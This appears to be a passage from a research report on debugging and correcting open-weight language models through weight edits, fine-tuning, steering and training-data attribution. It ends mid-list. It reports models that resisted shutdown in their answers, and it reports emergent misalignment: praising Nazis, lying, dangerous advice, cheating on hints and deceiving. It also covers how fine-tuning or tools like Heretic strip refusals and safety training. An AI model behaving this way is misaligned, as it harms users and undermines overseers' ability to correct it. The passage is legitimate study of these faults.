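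The researchers wrote that the edit lets Qwen finish answers it could already work out, and that fixing loops is different from making a model better at mathematics. Press coverage, however, described the result as a sixfold gain in mathematical ability. The researchers also had Astra try to improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. With the same budget of 50 passes, the MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, a gain Astra described as "not established".

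This near-null result fits the researchers' explanation, although one failed attempt on a much smaller model cannot show that editing never adds an ability. Removing an obstacle would be enough for debugging, but the edit only partly removed this one, since a third of the edited model's answers ran to the limit.

### Whether Astra read the weights

In the Qwen experiment, Astra wrote Python code and ran the model on practice problems. It looked directly at raw weights, without any tools, only for networks with between 17,000 and 172,000 weights. The title and summary of the MIT post suggest that Astra found the Qwen model's fault by looking at its weights. Matthew Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, disputed this the next day in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (2026), which lists the tools allowed in each experiment.

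Honnibal is right, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes AI will make weights as readable as source code. Astra found the loop direction by experimenting on the running model, comparing its activations on texts that Astra had written.

One of the small experiments did include a repair of a trained network from its raw weights. The network had 172,000 weights and controlled a simulated car that had to back up before jumping over a strip. The car failed in all 256 test episodes. Astra received the weights and a recording of one failure, then rewrote 3.5% of the weights in a single reply. The car succeeded in all 1,024 episodes that followed. However, the network was more than 4,000 times smaller than Qwen3.5-0.8B, and this was a single edit on a single task.

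Astra did much worse when it had to find a behavioural fault in a language model without running it. Takehi and colleagues asked it to pick the sycophantic model, the one inclined to flatter users, from pairs based on Gemma 3 270M. With only the weights and Python, it failed all four times. Once it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, it chose correctly for all three pairs, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

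*Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) also separates reading raw weights from editing models with code. Willison repeated one of the reading tests, in which the model must name the game a small network plays, and found that an open model on a laptop could do it.

Software engineer Sean Goedecke objected to the claim that Astra's abilities went well beyond what people can do. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that three lines of Python turn the first layer of a game-playing network into a heat map from which a person could often guess the game. For Qwen, Goedecke would have written looping and non-looping texts, compared the activations and weakened the weights responsible, which is what Astra did. Heretic, an open-source tool that removes refusals from models, works in much the same way.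 (Goedecke also writes that the loops began after 32,000 tokens, but that is where the test cut the looping answers off.)

This objection counts against the claim of a new kind of machine ability, but it supports the case for outside debugging. If a competent researcher could have made the repair with a known technique, then people with the weights can repair at least some faults without a frontier model. Astra still saved them the work of devising and running the tests.

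### Simpler ways to stop the loops

Wang and colleagues showed that the edit is a form of activation steering, which means adding or removing a direction in the activations while a model runs. Suppose that the edited neurons have activations *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on at some token, and that their original columns are *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. The edit changes the layer's output by

−α(*h*₁*u*ᵀ*w*₁ + *h*₂*u*ᵀ*w*₂ + …)*u*

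The edit always adds a multiple of *u* to the residual stream, and the activations determine how large that multiple is. A few lines of code could add the same vector without changing the weights. Wang and colleagues improved on Astra's edit by training the part that determines the size of the multiple. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers did.

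Barry replaced the eight-hour search for columns and strengths with a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints. The unknown is a list *v*, with one number for each column, and the push along *u* at a token with activations *h* is *v* · *h*. Barry labelled tokens from Qwen's own answers as looping or productive and asked for the *v* with the smallest total size that satisfies

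*v* · *h* ≤ −δ at looping tokens

|*v* · *h*| ≤ ε at productive tokens

Suppose two neurons have activations (2, 1) in loops and (0, 1) in productive reasoning, δ is 1, and ε is close to 0. Then *v* = (−0.5, 0) works. It pushes by −1 in loops and by 0 in productive reasoning. Its second entry is 0 because the second neuron has the same activation in both cases. With thousands of neurons, no solution meets every constraint, so Barry's program allows violations but penalizes them.

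The resulting edit changed eight columns in each layer, an eighth as many as Astra's. Barry wrote a solver that took about a minute for each calculation.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program with Barry's direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

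Barry found his own direction by applying a simple repetition detector to Qwen's answers, without help from a language model. Both versions still used the layers Astra had picked. But *Tree-Ising* (2026), which describes another edit for the same loops, scored every layer by how much it writes along the loop direction and also selected layers 15 and 19. Simple procedures can therefore do each part of Astra's search, at least now that people know which procedures to use.

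Syed compared Astra's edit with ordinary gradient training, a comparison the MIT post did not include. To make the training examples, Syed ran Qwen with thinking off on problems from a separate training set, kept 7,111 correct answers, and rewrote them in the format of thinking mode. Syed then used gradients to rank the weights by how strongly each affected the loss on these examples, and trained only the highest-ranked ones.

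With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4% on MATH-500. Training just 140 weights raised this to 39.0%, and training 1,398 raised it to 42.9%. Using fifty examples and about two minutes of training on one GPU gave nearly the same result. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised the score only to 16.3%, but training 139,750 random weights worked about as well as training deliberately selected ones. Astra's edit changed a similar number of weights, so changing only a small share of the model does not in itself show that the edit was precise.

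Syed then ran both kinds of edit under the MIT team's settings, with the longer limit. The scores count only answers that were finished and correct:

| Edit | MATH-500 | Answers that hit the limit | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's | 52.1% | 32.0% | 21,966 |
| Gradient training, 1,398 weights | 45.7% | 11.5% | 6,861 |
| Gradient training, 139,750 weights | 45.6% | 16.2% | 7,501 |
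| Astra's plus the 139,750-weight edit at half strength | 62.2% | 8.2% | 11,523 |

Astra's edit scored higher than the gradient edits at a limit of 32,768 tokens, but the gradient edits did better at every limit up to about 16,000. At 4,096 tokens, the 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. After Astra's edit, the model reasons at length and is usually right when it finishes, but it often doesn't finish. After gradient training, it stops early and makes more mistakes. Syed chose the half-strength combination after trying others on the same test problems, so its score may be slightly inflated, though the quarter-strength version scored almost as well, at 59.8%.

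The two repairs also act on different parts of the network. Most of the changes in Syed's 1,398-weight edit were in the first three layers, in columns attached to activations that hardly vary from token to token. Changing such a column adds nearly the same vector at every token. Many networks have weights called biases, which add a constant whatever the input is. Qwen3.5-0.8B has none in those layers, so the training seems to have built a substitute. To check this, Syed trained only four of these columns and calculated the three constant vectors equivalent to the changes. Adding these vectors to the unedited model gave 45.8% on 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for the trained version and 11.5% for the unedited model alone.

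Astra's edit and Syed's therefore stop the same loops from different layers, along nearly perpendicular directions, which suggests that at least one of them is a workaround. The random-direction control shows that the loop direction affects looping, but not that the fault originates in layers 15 and 19. Hase and colleagues similarly found that editing a fact successfully did not depend on finding where the model stored it. Nobody in this case showed what in Qwen's training produced the loops, so the repair gives Alibaba little help in preventing them in the next model.

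### Switching thinking off

Another remedy is to leave the weights unchanged and keep thinking mode off, which is how Alibaba supplies Qwen3.5-0.8B. Critics soon pointed out that the unedited model does nearly as well this way as the edited one does with thinking on. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) traces this claim to a message that the user carlostoledo1891 posted on 3 November in the MIT team's log repository.

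The user repeated the team's baseline test and got almost the same result, scoring 7.2% with 93.1% of answers hitting the limit. The user then ran the same weights with Alibaba's recommended settings for non-thinking mode, and the score rose to between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how the answers are counted. Only 6 of 2,000 answers hit the limit, compared with about 1,860 before. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the score was 30.0%, and the user agreed that the result depends on the limit as well as the model.

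Other tests support the claim. Jonathan Coletti's replication, which Novaknown also reports, gave 45.8% for the unedited model with thinking off and 50.2% for the edited model with thinking on. The edited model therefore scored about four points higher than the unedited model with thinking off, and more than forty points higher than the looping baseline. Syed, using different sampling settings, got 41.0% for the unedited model with thinking off.

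Takehi and colleagues replied that they had wanted a reasonable setting in which the model loops, and that turning thinking off "does not fix the weights". This is a fair point about debugging, because avoiding a broken feature does not fix it. However, they also departed from Alibaba's advice for thinking mode. They used a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens, whereas Alibaba recommended a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 81,920 tokens for competition mathematics. As Maier notes, they did not compare the edit with other ways of stopping loops, such as different sampling settings.

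For a user who only wants correct answers, the sensible first step was to turn thinking off, which often requires no access to the weights. The best argument for going further is that Syed's combined edit scored 62.2%, higher than any score reported with thinking off. The thinking mode apparently had some value that was lost by turning it off.

The repair also made the model slightly worse with thinking off. In Coletti's test, Astra's edit lowered the MATH-500 score in that mode by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3), GSM8K by 1.4 and IFEval by 1.7. Syed also found a lower MATH-500 score, 37.2% against 41.0%, but slightly higher scores on GSM8K and a coding test. A repairer who tested only the mode that was broken would miss this harm.

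### Repairing faults that researchers planted

Several groups have since damaged models deliberately to test whether AI could repair them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models a damaged copy of themselves. The team had overwritten eight neighbouring rows of one layer's feed-forward output matrix with random numbers, whose spread was 200 times that of the matrix's normal entries. The repairing model was intact, but it could read and run only the damaged copy. It was told that some values were corrupt, but not which ones. It could use Python, run the copy up to 20 times and read its activations, but the software blocked any kind of training.

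The damaged 27-billion-weight copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems before the repair and 33.0% after it. The undamaged model scored 57.2% on a larger set from the same source, so the repair restored somewhat more than half of its ability. The editor wrote new weights rather than recovering the original ones.

The repaired copy also regained 83% of the original's accuracy on six sets of image tasks, although the editor had tested it only on text. On ScreenSpot-v2, where the model has to click the right place in a screenshot, accuracy rose from 0% to 89%, compared with 93% for the original. This is good evidence that the editor had dealt with the damage itself instead of tuning the copy for mathematics. It is not evidence that AI systems can edit a model's visual parts equally well, and *Edits Without Abilities* cites earlier research in which edits to the language side of such models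 worked far better than edits to the vision side.

Smaller versions of Qwen3.5 failed. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4-billion and 9-billion ones submitted edits that still scored 0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but each smaller model had only one session with its damaged copy, so the evidence for a general rule is limited.

In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space Without Gradient Training?*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a repair depends on the AI's decisions. They damaged five models, with 70 million to 500 million weights, by adding one direction to 64 columns in each of two layers. This made the models favour hesitation words over the right answers in a narrow test of completing sentences with adjectives such as "hot" or "cold". An AI editor studied summaries of the damaged model and chose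 the layers, columns, strength and method of estimating the direction. Software then subtracted the estimated direction, using essentially the same formula as Astra's edit.

On one of the models, Pythia-70M, the AI's repair reached 65.62%, a fixed rule reached 66.15%, and an automated black-box search scored 0%. In a harder version that also damaged the attention weights, the AI and a simple script both raised the average over the five models from 24.89% to 71.25%. The recovery came mainly from having a suitable operation available, and the AI's judgement added little.

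That operation suited the fault unusually well, because the researchers had added one direction to a few columns and the tool removed one direction from a few columns. It still did not restore the original weights exactly. Bolla and colleagues give the example of a column (1, 2) to which the damage adds (3, 0), making (4, 2). Removing everything along the first axis gives (0, 2), which eliminates the damage but also the original 1, a loss that a behavioural test might not detect.

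Planted damage is also easier to find. The noisy rows in Fan and colleagues' experiment were around 200 times longer than normal ones, so a short program that measures the length of every row would find them without any understanding of the network. Faults from ordinary training need not leave an unusual number anywhere, because training adjusts all the weights together and the same neurons may serve useful purposes. Qwen's loops arose naturally, but they were a favourable case because a program can recognise repetition, one direction accounted for much of it, and the model could already solve many of the problems.

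A planted fault is also certain to have a repair, because the model worked before the researchers damaged it. With a natural fault, there may be no earlier working state to recover. When Bolla and colleagues applied their scripted repair to undamaged models, it produced only small gains or losses. But Fan and colleagues got improvements from the undamaged 27-billion-weight model, which sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. In the best of eight sessions, the model's own edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, but five sessions produced no edit worth keeping.

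## Correcting behaviour by further training or steering

People who download a model can also correct its behaviour without finding out which weights cause the fault. They can fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want. A less common method is activation steering, which changes the model's activations instead of its weights.

### Low-rank adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight, and the training program has to store several extra numbers for each weight it changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less memory. It leaves a matrix *W* as it is and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. In place of *W*, the layer then uses

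*W* + *BA*

If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, then *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The user chooses the rank *r*, which is usually small. With *r* = 1, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row, so the change has the same form as one ROME edit, although here training sets the numbers.

One attention matrix in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. At rank 32, its adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used adapters of this rank on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights, and rounded the original weights to 4 bits to save more memory. People can share a finished adapter as a small separate file or permanently add *BA* to *W*.

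Training adjusts *A* and *B* to make the example answers more likely. Nobody has to know where the fault is, but the loss doesn't measure behaviour that the examples leave out.

### R1 1776

In February 2025 Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, its decensored version of DeepSeek-R1. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* explains that a model censored to avoid the subject of Taiwan is less useful to someone asking how a Chinese invasion would affect Nvidia's share price.

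*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. Human experts listed about 300 topics that are censored in China, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about them in several languages. The classifier picked out 40,000 prompts, and Perplexity discarded any that contained personal information. It then produced factual answers to the rest, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned the model on the results.

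Perplexity tested the new model on 1,000 prompts about frequently censored subjects. Human and AI judges rated every answer uncensored, whereas the original model had censored about 85%. On three general benchmarks, the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a drop of less than one problem out of 30. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, concludes that the retraining had no impact on core reasoning, and these scores mostly support that. The censorship result is less certain, because the company that chose the training topics also wrote the test.

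The retraining probably did not have to teach the model much, because the weights already contained facts about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Rager and colleagues showed that starting DeepSeek's reasoning with the words "I know that" could lead it to describe the protests in detail.

Rounding the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 to 8 bits brought the refusals back. Rounding adds no information about Chinese politics, so the tendency to refuse must have survived the retraining in some form. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning changed many weights by less than a rounding step. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.01, a weight that training moved from 0.512 to 0.514 becomes 0.51, just as it would have without the training.

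This was one 8-bit conversion of the smaller model, so it does not show that every compressed copy censors its answers. But Perplexity's page on Hugging Face lists twelve quantised versions of the full 671-billion-weight model, and the published score of 100% does not cover any of them.

### Activation steering

The basic formula for steering is

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where *h* is the residual stream for a token at a chosen layer, *v* is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour that *v* represents. To remove a direction altogether, the program subtracts whatever part of *h* lies along it:

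*h*′ = *h* − (*u*ᵀ*h*)*u*

Here *u* is the direction scaled to length one. Astra's edit to the small Qwen model used the same subtraction, but applied it to weights instead of activations.

Astra found *v* in the usual way, by subtracting the average activations for one set of texts from the average for a contrasting set. Suppose the average is (3, 1) for cautious answers and (1, 2) for reckless ones. The difference, (2, −1), points towards caution. Steering with α = 0.5 changes a vector (0, 4) to (1, 3.5). Vetter and colleagues instead took their directions from published sparse autoencoders. They looked for features whose activity differed between a well-behaved and a badly behaved version of a model, then steered with each candidate to see whether it affected the behaviour.

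Steering has no effect if its strength, α, is too small, and makes the model write nonsense if α is too large. Researchers therefore try several values and often cap the share of incoherent answers, for example at 10%. Users can turn steering off or change its strength for each request. However, the correction isn't stored in the weights, so someone who receives only the weights doesn't get it.

### IBM's debugging tool

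vLLM normally gives users no way to change a model's activations. IBM's researchers wrote vLLM-Hook, an open-source add-on, to make this possible. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models*, published shortly after the industry's open letter of July 2026, presents the tool as an example of the control that open weights provide.

The article describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant correctly recommends the bank's products 99% of the time but recommends a rival's the other 1%. The bank would upload the wrong answers, and vLLM-Hook would identify "exactly which connections" seem to be responsible and apply a fix. Irene Ko, one of the developers, says this involves "almost no additional cost".

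*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report, describes a tool that does less than this. vLLM-Hook records or changes the parts of a model that users name in a configuration file. A sample file for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B lists 41 attention heads that somebody had already identified as important. Working out what to put in the file is "beyond the current scope" of the project, so the bank's engineers would have to diagnose the fault themselves, with methods such as activation patching, before the tool could help.

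The evidence on running time is better. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), a presentation at a machine-learning conference, reports timings for the tool on two tasks. Steering a small Microsoft model took 2.712 seconds, compared with 2.672 seconds without steering. Steering with Hugging Face's standard library took 25.122 seconds, although much of that gap may be because the library is slower in general. Checking for prompt injection, an attack that slips new instructions into a model's input, added about 1% to the running time, compared with 9% for having a language model check the prompt separately.

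These are measurements of speed, and neither the report nor the presentation measures how often vLLM-Hook corrects a fault or how a correction affects answers that were already right. The project's GitHub page, IBM's *vLLM.hook*, lists safety checks, document ranking and better instruction following as example applications. The tool makes steering practical in a working service for someone who already has a good direction, but no published evidence yet supports the diagnosis in the bank example.

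### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The requests had not asked for security holes, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" here means malicious or encouraging harmful acts, though each paper scores answers a little differently.

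According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone did not cause it. The model's behaviour also depended on what the training answers implied about whoever gave them.

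The effect also occurs in open models. Vetter and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 5,400 pieces of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. Versions trained on good advice about the same subjects gave misaligned answers at most 0.42% of the time.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, offer an explanation based on experiments at OpenAI. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Making one of these characters more active easily makes bad advice more likely, but it also affects the model's answers on every other subject. They found a direction in the model's activations, which they named the toxic persona, that was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters.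 Adding this direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

When someone repairs a model by fine-tuning, mistakes in the new examples can make the model misaligned more broadly, as well as teaching it those mistakes. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers and saw mild misalignment once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code only once 75% was wrong. Someone who tested only for the original fault would not notice this. Most of these experiments used bad answers on purpose, so they do not show that careful repairs usually cause such damage. But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, and it became slightly incoherent and misaligned within five to ten training steps.

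### Reversing the damage

Emergent misalignment took little training to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, even though the advice was unrelated to programming.

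However, the model repaired with health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the same subject undo the bad training more effectively, while unrelated ones mainly stop it from spreading. They also warn that such light training may not correct other kinds of misbehaviour.

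Vetter and colleagues reversed the effect in open models by steering. Some of their best results came from strengthening directions that the bad training had weakened. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from models trained on harmful medical advice.

| Model | What the strengthened direction represents | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims about being an assistant | 22.92% | 1.67% |
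| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% |

Steering with a random feature almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the choice of feature matters, but it is hard to predict which one will work. Only about 20% of the features that looked relevant could make an aligned model misaligned, and in Qwen and Gemma 2 the most powerful of these did not reliably correct a misaligned model. Models trained on harmful security advice were harder to correct. Steering also did not change the rate of incoherent answers. The tests used eight questions with 30 answers each, which is enough to detect a fall from 23% to 2% but not to find rare side effects.

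*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that misalignment can also be prevented by removing a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers, compared with 27.7% after the same fine-tuning without the removal. Editing the weights afterwards did not remove the tendency to give misaligned answers. Someone about to fine-tune an open model can use this method, but it can't fix a fault already present in the downloaded weights.

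### Removed or only suppressed

A repaired model may no longer have the fault, or it may have learned not to show it. Researchers often test this by training the model on bad examples again and measuring how quickly the fault returns. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two faults they had planted in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. One version of the model cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. The other had emergent misalignment from training on insecure code.

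The paper compares ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with its own method, PEARL. PEARL cuts off the faulty model's bad answers at random points, has the model continue them, and rewards continuations that return to good behaviour. This is meant to teach the model to recover from a bad start as well as to begin well. The percentages show how often each fault occurred.

| Fault and repair | Before repair | After repair | After retraining on bad examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
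|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, SFT | 70.3% | 5.9% | 35.5% (2,000 examples) | 11.1% |
| Cheating, PEARL | 70.3% | 2.0% | 21.8% (2,000 examples) | 4.1% |
| Misalignment, SFT | 29.5% | 3.83% | 14.82% (18,000 examples) | Little change |
| Misalignment, PEARL | 29.5% | 1.02% | Under 2% (18,000 examples) | Little change |

PEARL did better on this model, but not everywhere. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, SFT resisted 2,000 new cheating examples better than PEARL did.

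The fourth column is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks. The original model followed the hints 26.1% of the time, and training on 2,000 cheating examples raised this to 70.3%. After the SFT repair, another 2,000 cheating examples raised the rate only to 35.5%. The model picked up the fault more slowly the second time, so it may have been learning it afresh. The last column is more worrying in practice, because training on ordinary reasoning nearly doubled the cheating in the model repaired with SFT, even though it wasn't meant to bring the cheating back.

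Other repairs fail much faster. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model trained to stop giving deceptive answers. It still deceived only 2–3% of the time after retraining on ten deceptive examples, but 88.3% of the time after 25. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model to stop it from producing a memorised secret. One to three training steps on the secret brought it back. A probe gives clearer evidence that the edit had suppressed the secret without erasing it, because probing does not involve retraining the model. The probe could still detect the secret's trace in the edited model's activations with a perfect score.

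Changing the prompt can also expose a suppressed fault. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless answers. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which made the prompts look more like the insecure-code examples, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

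That rate is low, and the repair would be good enough for many purposes. Mixing the good examples with the bad ones from the start worked much less well. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 25.0% of the time when asked for Python strings. Someone who downloads a model with an unknown training history could therefore run the usual questions, find nothing wrong, and still have a misaligned coding assistant.

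R1 1776 is the most useful of these cases for judging real repairs, because its fault came from a developer's ordinary training and returned without retraining or a special prompt. It suggests that fine-tuning can leave natural faults in place, not just planted ones. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which a little fine-tuning undid safety training, so the access that lets people correct a model also lets others remove its safeguards.

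A suppressed fault may never reappear for someone who runs the repaired model exactly as it was tested. But people who download open models often fine-tune or quantise them again, and they need to retest for the old fault each time.

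## Tracing a behaviour back to the training data

Fine-tuning and steering correct only the finished model. To keep a fault out of the next model, someone has to find the training examples that caused it. Estimating which examples caused a behaviour is called training data attribution.

### Removing an example and retraining

In the ideal test, a researcher removes one example *z* from the training data, trains the model again from the start, and compares the two models on an answer *q*:

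effect of *z* = loss on *q* without *z* − loss on *q* with *z*

If the result is positive, the model gives the answer a lower probability without the example, so the example supported it.

Two training runs on identical data can also differ by chance, so the comparison must be repeated. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution methods, reports a test of just 50 examples on GPT-2 small. The researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models each with a different example removed, then repeated this with 49 other random seeds. That took 2,550 training runs for 50 examples, while Olmo 3's pretraining data contains more than a billion documents. *Concept Influence* (2026) says this kind of test takes too much computation to be practical even for small models.

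The test can also mislead. If two web pages state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would stop the model from reproducing the fact.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of an example without retraining. Statisticians invented the technique, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The calculation imagines giving one example slightly more weight in training, works out how the model's weights would shift, and then works out how that shift would change the behaviour:

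influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) gives the rate at which the loss on the example *z* changes with each weight, and ∇*f* gives the same for *f*. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss on the whole training set curves. Its inverse accounts for the other examples, since the weights move further in directions where those examples hardly constrain them. With *N* training examples, multiplying the influence by −1/*N* estimates the effect on *f* of removing *z*.

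For example, a model might have a single weight θ and be trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6. Its loss on each number is half the squared distance from θ, so training sets θ to the mean, 3. For the number 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3. The curvature is 1, and if *f* is θ, its gradient is also 1. The influence is therefore 3. Dividing by the number of examples, removing the 6 should change θ by −3/3 = −1, to 2. Actual retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because the 6 made up a third of the data. In a model this simple, the error almost disappears when there are thousands of examples.

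For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, or 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of *H* from two much smaller matrices. They still had to compute a gradient for every training passage they considered, so they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

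The formula also assumes that training has settled at a single best set of weights, but developers usually stop training large models before that point. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks match real retraining poorly. The scores more closely match the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model.

The results can still be informative. One test traced an answer in which an assistant objected to being shut down. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal does not want the crew to leave. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages only shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing". Grosse and colleagues also found that influence usually came from many passages, which makes it harder to remove a fault by deleting a few documents.

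### Checking the scores

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high scores identify the training data that a model's answers depend on. They trained small GPT-2-style models twice, once on all the text and once without the sentences containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the models got right when trained with those sentences and wrong when trained without them, so the sentences must have mattered. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set.

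The share reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars". It was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", although an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences for those pronouns every time.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were less directly relevant. For example, a model could learn something about "the boy hurt himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the fact's two names, such as Paris without France.

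Removing the sentences behind a fact from the training data often did not stop a model from getting the fact right. Among facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in Wikipedia, the model trained on the full data got 20.5% right. After the researchers deleted those sentences, and many that mentioned just one of the names, the figure was still 17.3%. Some answers even improved when a plausible wrong answer was removed. With "Warsaw" gone from the data, for example, a model could correctly choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, but the results suggest that even a simple fact may have no clear set of source documents.

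### Searching and reading the data

Text matching is much faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an Olmo model's answer with all of the model's training data, which is 4.6 trillion tokens for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2. The tool uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. For each point in the answer, it finds the longest passage starting there that also occurs word for word in the data. It keeps the longer and more unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens.

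OLMoTrace once found a line of arithmetic from a correct answer to a competition problem in the post-training data. Such searches can help answer Marcus's question about whether a model saw a benchmark's answers during training. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not mean the document caused the answer. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. The model wrongly wrote that he worked at Anthropic, and none of the documents OLMoTrace displayed explained the mistake. One was about another man and matched only the words "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in".

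Two other methods search for examples that resemble the behaviour, rather than examples that share its wording. A probe can score each training document by how far the model's activations on it point in the direction of the behaviour. An AI judge can instead read each document and rate how likely it is to encourage the behaviour. Neither method calculates how the model would behave if it had been trained without the document, so researchers have to check the results by retraining.

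All of these methods need the training documents, and the check also needs the checkpoint from before the training stage being studied. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) therefore consider models released without their pretraining data unsuitable for this kind of work, even if their weights are open. A substitute dataset may differ from the real one in the part that matters. The one exception is that people who fine-tune an open-weight model on their own examples have the data for that stage and can investigate what it added.

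### Deleting the examples that seem responsible

The most direct test of whether attribution can repair an assistant is *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post that Rosser and Lee published in July 2026. Josh Engels and Neel Nanda supervised the work, which was done in MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

Repeating Ai2's full supervised fine-tuning for every test would have cost too much, so they built a reduced version. They started from the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 as it was after mid-training and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Ai2's fine-tuning data for its reasoning model. They then chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning than before:

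- using bold type and other formatting
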